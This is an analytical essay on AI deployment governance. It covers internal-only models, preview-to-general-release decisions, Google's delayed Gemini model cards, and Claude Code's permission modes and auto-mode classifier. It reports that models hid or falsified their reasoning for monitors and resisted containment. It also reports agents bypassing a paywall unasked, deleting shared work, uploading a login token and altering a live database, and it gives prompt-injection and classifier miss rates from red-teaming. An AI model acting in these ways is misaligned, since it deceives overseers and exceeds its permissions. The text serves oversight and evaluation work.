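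The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" may be a small share of two large workforces. They describe a debate, not a policy that either company has adopted. But they gave specific reasons. They said the newest models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of them hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The reply addresses the fear that executives will release a dangerous model for profit. But a slower release means a longer period of internal use, unless OpenAI delays internal use too.

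Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. The delay is better evidence of that willingness than the statement, because it set Anthropic back against its competitors.

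A company could end up with an internal-only model without choosing to, just by postponing the release a few times while its staff keep using the model. Each postponement would look cautious, and nobody would have to ask whether the model was safe for the staff.

### Misuse and scrutiny

Keeping a model internal protects the public very well from criminal misuse, because criminals can't log in to it. The company can also use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable one, or give other defenders access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. If something goes wrong, withdrawing the model from employees is much easier than withdrawing it from the public, which OpenAI found difficult with GPT-4o.

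Limiting access does far less about dangers that come from the model itself. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Everyday work can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny summarizes an Axios report that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Keeping the project internal did not prevent this, though the harm seems to have been slight, since Anthropic says Claude did not reach any voter registration system or individual records.

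Internal use also excludes many of the people who might notice a problem. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. The lack of reports counted as evidence only because people outside Anthropic were using the model, so it would not count for a model that never leaves the company.

A release is also an occasion for outside testing. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day the model launched, and contributed another evaluation to the document Anthropic published about Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). If a model has no launch, the company has to make a deliberate effort to arrange outside testing.

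For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review private evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside a company. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers the questions this arrangement raises about independence.

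This is real scrutiny, but it depends on the company's permission. Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's November assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a fair reason, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself during that study, and Anthropic did not offer.

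In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly a warning about depending too much on evaluators like her own employer. Reason, a libertarian magazine with a much lower opinion of safety advocates, shares the worry about secrecy. Its article *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

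Which argument is stronger depends on why the company is holding the model back. Keeping it internal solves most of the problem if the danger is that outsiders would use it for hacking. But if the model may deceive the people it works for, employees are the most exposed, and they have probably connected it to the company's code.

### A rule that researchers use only released models

Brinton proposes closing the gap by allowing labs to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton does not expect this rule alone to control the pace of AI progress, but argues that it is clear, would not ruin the companies' revenue and would still let the United States keep a lead over China.

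The proposal creates a good incentive. If engineers wanted the new model, their company would first have to make it safe enough for everyone, and outsiders could examine the same model the engineers used. Based on the figures above, researchers would give up an average lead of two to four months.

But the same incentive could make companies release models too early. Suppose a company has a model that can help criminals break into hospitals. At present, it can keep the model internal while it improves the safeguards. Under Brinton's rule, every week of waiting would also delay the company's research, giving managers a new reason to decide that the safeguards were good enough.

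The rule also needs to define "released". If a limited release like Project Glasswing counts, a company could comply by selling access to a few friendly firms at a very high price. If only general availability counts, a government order like the one against Fable 5 would also force the company's researchers to stop using the model, even if officials hadn't intended that.

The rule also needs an exemption for evaluations, because staff have to run a model to find out whether it is fit to release. But evaluations can be dangerous too, and the attack on Hugging Face came from one. Engineers might start to describe ordinary work as testing to qualify for the exemption. An inspector could check this only by seeing what the company runs on its own computers, and outsiders currently get that access by invitation from the company.

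The rule's main weakness is its premise that a model unsafe for the public is also unsafe for research. This is true of a model that lies to its users or breaks out of its sandbox, but not of one whose only fault is that it would help burglars. A narrower rule would probably work better. It would require a model to pass the company's public-release tests of the model's own behavior before staff use it for ordinary work. The company could skip the tests of how well the model resists misuse by strangers, and would not have to release anything.

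### What to settle before internal access begins

If Hanley's evaluation goes well and the company's engineers ask for the new model in February 2027, Lindqvist, the head of security, should settle the terms of their access before any of them logs in.

She first needs to know who may use the model. "All staff" is too vague because it might include contractors and the software agents that employees run under their own names. She could begin with 40 named engineers and require separate approval for any agent that calls the model without a person present.

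The permitted work needs limits too. Writing and testing ordinary code is a sensible place to start. Lindqvist should be slower to approve using the model to train its successor, because the company would find that use hardest to give up. She should not let the model modify the system that monitors it.

The monitor has to run from the first day and cover every session in which the model can use tools. Someone outside the engineering team should test it by staging forbidden actions to see whether it raises an alert. If the monitor goes down, access to the model should stop until it is back. Otherwise, engineers who start working without it for an afternoon may still be doing so a month later.

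The last thing to settle is what would force a new decision, such as a fixed end date, a new version of the model, a request for wider permissions or a serious alert. Lindqvist should also include the postponement or cancellation of the public release, which is easy to overlook. If that happens, internal access should stop until she has read the reasons and approved it again, because whatever made the model unfit for customers may also make it unfit for the engineers.

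## Moving a research preview to general release

If Lindqvist's company does release the model, it will probably label it a research preview at first. A few months later the product team will ask to drop the label. By then customers will be using the model for real work, so the request may look like a formality. Lindqvist should treat it as a decision about every limit and warning attached to the preview.

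The person preparing the release first lists the preview's limits. She has to search launch posts, welcome screens, help pages, contracts and default settings, because companies put limits in all of these. Beside each limit, she writes whether the company met the condition for lifting it, replaced it with another protection, or dropped it. If the condition was met, she needs a measurement and the threshold it had to reach. If the limit was replaced, she needs a test of the new protection, and if it was dropped, she needs a reason why the company can accept the risk. She also records the evidence and the name of the person who decided. The list includes limits that will stay in force, because people tend to assume that a finished product has none.

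When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex as a research preview in May 2025, Codex could not use the internet while it worked on a task. In June, OpenAI let users turn on internet access and restrict it to approved sites, but kept it off by default. The right entry for the original limit is "replaced", because a setting that each user controls took the place of a limit on everyone. "Met" would wrongly imply that someone had shown the access to be safe.

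### Operator's limits, one by one

Operator was an OpenAI agent that could fill in forms and order groceries through its own web browser. It is a convenient case because the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), lists its limits and safeguards in detail. Six months later, OpenAI moved Operator's functions into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and announced that it would close the separate Operator site.

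| Limit or warning in January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it | Widened to the Plus and Team plans in July 2025, and to Enterprise and Edu in August |
| It works only through a web browser | Dropped. ChatGPT agent can also run code and read files in connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI limited the code tool's network access |
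| It should ask before submitting an order or sending an email, and decline banking transactions | OpenAI says it expanded Operator's controls |
| It has trouble with complex interfaces, such as those for making slideshows | Partly overcome. ChatGPT agent can make slides by running code |

The dates come from the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), and most of the rest comes from its *ChatGPT agent system card*. A system card, or model card, is a company's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.

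The first row is the weakest because an outsider can confirm that OpenAI widened access, but not that it met the condition it had set for doing so. OpenAI had promised to widen access "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale", but it did not say in the launch post what would make it confident or who would judge.

A reviewer who checked only the old limits would also have missed a new risk. Operator was a browser tool, while ChatGPT agent combined browsing with long research tasks and running code. OpenAI treated the new agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards under its safety framework. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. A company that merges a preview into another product needs to assess the combination as well as the parts.

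### What the label changes

Dropping a preview label mostly changes what a company owes its customers. Google Cloud makes no commitments about technical support or reliability for its previews and, unless it states otherwise, intends them only for test environments. It considers generally available products ready for real work and, where applicable, covers them with a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about reliability.

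The label also affects how quickly a company can retire a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner, but notice for a preview can be as short as two weeks. In practice OpenAI has often given previews longer. It gave about three months' notice for GPT-4.5, for the reasoning model o1-preview and for a model that operates computers. In November 2026 it gave similar notice for a preview model specialized in cybersecurity. OpenAI presumably knows that customers build on previews despite its advice not to use them for critical work.

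A company can also change a preview while people are using it. In May 2025 Google released a new version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview and redirected requests for the March version to it. Google presented this as a convenience in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, since developers did not have to do anything. But developers who had tested the March version were now running a model they had not tested.

Liability terms also usually change when a product moves to general release. Google, for example, puts many products that have not reached general availability under separate terms. Such terms commonly provide software "as is", without a warranty, and limit what the supplier would pay if it failed. They bind the customer who accepted them, but not the owner of a website that the customer's browser agent damages.

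Preview status does not limit how many people use a product. Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" and put it into a range of its products on the same day (Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*), including its search engine (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). Google Cloud's rule about test environments was written for business customers, and ordinary search users are not running test environments.

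A cap on users limits exposure. Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. It reported that hidden instructions on web pages still hijacked the agent in 11.2% of its attack tests, even with new defenses. Without the cap, the "preview" label would have given little protection. Before raising such a cap, a reviewer should ask for the current failure rate and multiply it by the new number of users.

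### Twelve previews and how they ended

The table below covers twelve previews that companies launched between 2023 and 2025, chosen to include both successes and withdrawals. Each has a public start date and a known later history. Famous products are over-represented, and so is OpenAI, which accounts for eight of the twelve partly because it publishes a long list of retired models. Small previews that companies quietly abandoned are unlikely to appear. The twelve are therefore examples of what can happen to a preview, and they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

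The preview stage ends when the company releases a finished version or withdraws the preview, whichever comes first.

| Preview | Start | Stated conditions | End of preview stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Search Generative Experience | May 2023 | Experiment for people who opted in | May 2024 | Became AI Overviews, on by default |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Not yet suited to production use | April 2024 | Finished version released, but the preview stayed available until 2026 |
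| OpenAI's Assistants API, a tool for building agents | November 2023 | Beta | August 2026 | Shut down in favor of a newer tool |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | Early version of a reasoning model | December 2024 | Finished version released; preview withdrawn in July 2025 |
| OpenAI's Realtime API, a tool for voice applications | October 2024 | Beta | August 2025 | Finished version released; beta removed in May 2026 |
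| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the United States | July 2025 | Functions moved into ChatGPT agent; site closed |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Long-term availability to developers undecided | July 2025 | Withdrawn from the API |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | March 2025 | Selected developers | July 2026 | Withdrawn; OpenAI recommended a general model instead |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | "Experimental" | June 2025 | General availability |
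| OpenAI's Codex | May 2025 | Certain paid plans; no internet access during tasks | October 2025 | General availability |
| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | Still in beta in December 2025 | Open to all paying subscribers by then |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | "In preview" | 2026 | Preview shut down; Gemini 3.1 Pro followed |

Google Cloud reports that its preview stage lasts about six months on average. For the ten previews above with usable start and end dates, the median is about five and a half months. The mean is nearly ten months because a few previews lasted far longer than the rest, including the Assistants API, which was in preview for almost three years. The comparison is rough, since Google Cloud's figure covers many kinds of business software and these are mostly well-known AI products. Still, six months is a reasonable point for a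 reviewer to ask questions. If a preview is a year old and nobody has decided what to do with it, the team should have to explain why.

Some previews also stayed in use after the finished version came out. The GPT-4 Turbo preview remained available to developers for almost two years after its replacement was released, and perhaps longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one list and 23 October in another. Keeping an old version gives customers time to switch, but a reviewer who has approved the finished product may not realize that people are still using the preview.

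Six of the twelve ended without a finished version under the same name. Google renamed and expanded one, the Search Generative Experience, and companies withdrew the other five. In all six cases, the company offered something else for the same work. For example, OpenAI closed Operator but continued to offer an agent that acts on websites for its users. A company should therefore attach its limits to what a product does, because limits attached to a product's name may disappear when the name changes.

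GPT-4.5 came closest to a real withdrawal. When OpenAI launched the model in February 2025, it warned that GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run and that the company had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. In April, OpenAI announced that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service developers use to build on its models, and recommended a cheaper model, GPT-4.1.

By then others had built on GPT-4.5. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, until 7 July to switch. In June, with less than a month left, VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported anguish and confusion among developers. OpenAI went ahead and had less trouble than it did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT a month later, perhaps because it had warned people from the start and given them a date.

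Google tested AI-written answers for a year on people who had signed up for its Search Generative Experience, then began showing them to everyone in the United States as AI Overviews. Within days, users were sharing absurd results, including advice to put glue on pizza, and Google added restrictions. The year of testing had not prevented this. Volunteers know they are trying an experiment, and there are far fewer of them to ask strange questions. A company can reduce this problem by widening access in stages and checking the error rate at each one.

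### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it Google's most intelligent model and labeled it "experimental". Google did not publish a model card. Within days it opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME reported.

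Google had made three commitments to publish this sort of information, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code with a similar requirement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

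On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, meant to put the model out in a limited way and learn from users' feedback. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch.

Google had opened the model to its free users days before Doshi gave this reason for delaying the document, so the reason no longer applied. It could have been a good one if only a few hundred testers had the model. On its mapping platform, Google uses "experimental" for prototypes that are generally suitable only for test environments, but the Gemini team was using the word for something it wanted as many people as possible to try.

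Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then it had relabelled essentially the same model a "preview", according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager", as quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google said that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

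On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included detailed results. A later revision, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), reported that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It had not reached the higher level at which Google thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further protections. Google planned to test models more often and speed up its work on protections.

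Outsiders would have wanted to know this result in March. Regardless of the label, Google either had the result at launch and could have published it then, or opened the model to the public before completing one of its most important tests.

The card contains some of what a good promotion record needs. Google named the body that made the release decisions, its Responsibility and Safety Council, but no individual. It also explained that it had checked the May replacement for the March model by repeating some tests in cybersecurity, where it had seen the warning, and relying on the March results in other areas. On one set of 48 hacking challenges, the March version solved 21 and the May version 22. Retesting only the area of greatest concern is a sensible compromise when a team updates a preview every few weeks.

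Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available in June, and Google published a longer technical report that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to disclose which outsiders test each model and when.

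Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and the wording of those commitments partly supports it. The Seoul pledge required it to assess risks before deploying a model, but the promise to "publicly report" the results had no deadline. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the first of these. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In April, Google would not answer direct questions about whether government institutes had tested the model. It told TIME only in August that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute after the release. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

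The label delayed a sparse version of the safety document by about three weeks and a useful version by almost five. This was possible because the commitments were voluntary and did not define what counted as a release. The harm was probably small, since Google concluded that the model was not yet dangerous, but Google would have had the same excuse for the delay if the results had been worse.

### What Google publishes now

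Google has since shown that a preview can have a model card on its first day. It released Gemini 3 Pro in preview on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model's card. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than in earlier cards. That month, it also published a separate report on the most severe risks.

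The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, the day of the general release. That month Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on misuse, loss of control and independent testing. If the card first appeared on that date, the cyber defenders who got Argon early had it for 13 days before the public could read the card. This delay is much easier to defend than the one in 2025, because Google had chosen these users and could brief them directly.

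The practice may not be consistent yet. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google opened another model to developers and consumers on 10 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's list still had no separate card for Carbon, though Google may have covered the model in another document.

Gemini 2.0 Pro, an older model, has no card of its own. According to a footnote in the same list, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google later published some of its test results for comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But under the policy Doshi described, a card is due at the production launch, and Gemini 2.0 Pro never had a production launch. The parliamentarians' definition would close this loophole, because a card would be due as soon as the public could use the model, whatever Google called it.

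## Widening what an AI agent may do without approval

Google's launch posts and dated model cards are a public record of its decisions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when a programmer gives an agent more freedom, the only record may be a line in a settings file. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Code. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people answer the agent's permission requests, then changed the default so that most users rarely see those requests.

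### From one approval to a standing rule

In manual mode, Claude Code requires the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program or delete a folder. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt for permission to run a project's tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again, or refuse.

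The second option creates an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. For a shell command, the rule is permanent and applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. (Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.) Someone who wanted fewer interruptions that afternoon has granted an exemption with no end date. The saved rule contains little more than the scope, which is one of the eight entries in a good exemption record.

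Users can also write their own allow-rules, and small differences in wording can change how much a rule permits. A rule for "git log" commands lets Claude look through a project's history, while a rule for all "git" commands also lets it delete work. A rule for anything run through Python permits almost everything, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts. Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, so the isolation is a compensating control for the missing prompts. The first time a user starts a session in this mode, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility. It saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions, even if someone has since connected the machine to the company's network.

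Bypass mode still shows a few approval prompts, including one for commands that would delete the user's home directory. Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously", that removes this prompt too. Claude Code ignores the setting if it appears in its settings files, and normally prints a notice at startup when the setting is on, which makes it harder to forget that it is on.

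### How people answer the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan they dislike without thinking it dangerous.

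Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing tools such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allowed almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

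A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these may have run in isolated environments, as Anthropic advises, but the figure does not distinguish them from sessions on ordinary laptops.

Anthropic had reasons to worry about the second group. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of work, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the model was trying to help but did more than the user had intended.

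### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. In this mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval, but most shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer require it.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check then reasons about the actions it flags and clears most of the false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

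Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier. This is a sensible way to handle exemptions that users have probably forgotten. But Claude Code restores the rules as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so nobody has to decide whether to keep them.

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

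In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the new action too.

Anthropic considered the auto mode preview a substantial improvement for people who already skipped permissions, but called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

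### What happened to the March advice

Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), recommended using the preview of auto mode in isolated environments because the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intention was unclear or if it had too little information about the environment. On 10 July, Anthropic made auto mode generally available. It added one line to the top of the post and left the advice unchanged.

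On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but it did not repeat the advice about isolation in the announcement. By late November, Anthropic gave that advice in its documentation only for bypass mode. It warned there that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

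| Advice or limit | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users have to turn auto mode on (March) | New sessions start in it unless the user or organization has chosen otherwise | Replaced by a notice and the option to switch back |
| Use it in isolated environments (March) | Missing from the August announcement; by November it applied only to bypass mode | Dropped |
| It suits people who skip permissions, or tasks where careful checking isn't worth the effort (March) | It became the default for careful reviewers too | Replaced by a comparison with the average user |
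| Review high-stakes infrastructure changes yourself (March) | Anthropic repeated this in August and gave similar advice in November | Kept |
| Enterprise and cloud customers have to opt in while administrators review the change (August) | By late November it was the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan | Met as to time, though nothing public shows whether administrators reviewed it |

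Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem that first led it to recommend isolation. By August the classifier could detect whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, but it still missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic may have thought the improved classifier made isolation unnecessary for routine work, or it may have found that hardly anyone followed the advice. The August announcement gives neither explanation.

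The change of default was otherwise closer to promotion than to drift. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and published its evidence a week before the change. The post announcing general availability four weeks earlier had included no evidence.

Anthropic didn't change the mode of users who had already chosen one, though it showed them a one-time prompt inviting them to switch. It automatically moved everyone who had never chosen a mode to the new default. If these users behave like the Harvard employees who kept their old health plans, most will stay with the default.

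On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. According to Anthropic's (2026) release notes for Claude Science, its research tool, auto mode is on by default wherever it is available, so the tool can run code and use connected services without asking about every step. The evidence for this extension is weaker because the August figures apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can usually test code by running it and restore an earlier version if it fails, but nobody can undo a mistaken email that an agent sends to a customer.

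### The study of 1,053 testers

The strongest evidence for the new default came from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

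| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed. They caught about 5% of the commands auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

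As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue cannot fully explain the testers' mistakes, because even those who had seen few prompts approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

One likely reason is that the code wasn't theirs, so the testers would lose nothing if it was damaged. A developer who has spent a year building a database may look more closely at a command that would delete it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

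The design may also have favored auto mode. In March the classifier's main weakness was judging whether the user had really agreed to an action. Real users have an advantage here because they know what they meant by "clean up the branches". A hired tester looking at an obviously dangerous command has less chance to use that knowledge.

Anthropic also chose the standard for comparison, and it benefits if its agents work longer without stopping. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for modest bias to explain. But the study compares auto mode with inattentive reviewers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in March that a careful reviewer may do better.

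Independent replication would help. One outside paper, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), compares auto mode with other approval systems. It uses Anthropic's rules and instructions but another company's model as the classifier, so the comparison covers the design of auto mode more than the product customers use.

### Attacks and real sessions

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI models, to attack the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

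Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had used the attacks in one set to make its changes. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes worked. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop methods for testing such monitors, which is a more modest purpose than certifying a new default.

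The analysis of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but its sample is selective. Anthropic used only sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model then rated how much harm each action could do and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

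These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. At that time users still chose auto mode for themselves, and they may have chosen it for safer work. In that case, manual sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to compare similar tasks or assign users to a mode at random.

The most impressive result in the August announcement is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier stops attacks. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks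 to prevent.

By the same calculation used earlier for the shuttle flights, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate for each model is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count separately. If the ten runs of each scenario are near-copies, only 72 count, and the bound rises to about 4%. Neither bound covers kinds of attack that were not in the test. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked in about 80% of his attempts.

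### More freedom, more interruptions

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people gave Claude Code more freedom as they used it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

This could be drift, because the increase was gradual and Anthropic attributes it to users' steadily growing trust. A user who trusts the agent because nothing has gone wrong in 700 sessions is reasoning much as NASA's managers did.

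But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which would be a deliberate choice. Since manual approval was the default at the time, some of them may also have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start and only later found the setting.

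The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that works without permission prompts also gives its user fewer chances to refuse a command before it runs, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Stopping an agent after it has deleted something is much less useful than refusing the command.

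The groups may differ in other ways. People who reach 750 sessions are probably more enthusiastic or more skilled than those who stop after ten, and Anthropic notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The February figures show that more experienced users give the agent more freedom and that many of them still pay attention, but not how many users decided the extra freedom was safe or whether they were right.

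Based on the study, Anthropic advised against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The later experiment supports this advice, since a reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands is not much of a safeguard. But this doesn't show that watching the agent works better, because nobody measured how many dangerous actions the watchers caught.

### Rehberger's objection

Rehberger had made a broader argument in December 2025, three months before auto mode appeared. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as arguing that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies lower their guard or stop asking a human, and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for strong security. He called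 this normalization of deviance, borrowing Vaughan's idea.

His argument applies well to bypass mode and the broad allow-rules. After millions of harmless commands, users come to see the approval prompts as a nuisance, but those commands are little evidence of what the agent will do when a web page contains instructions to steal a password.

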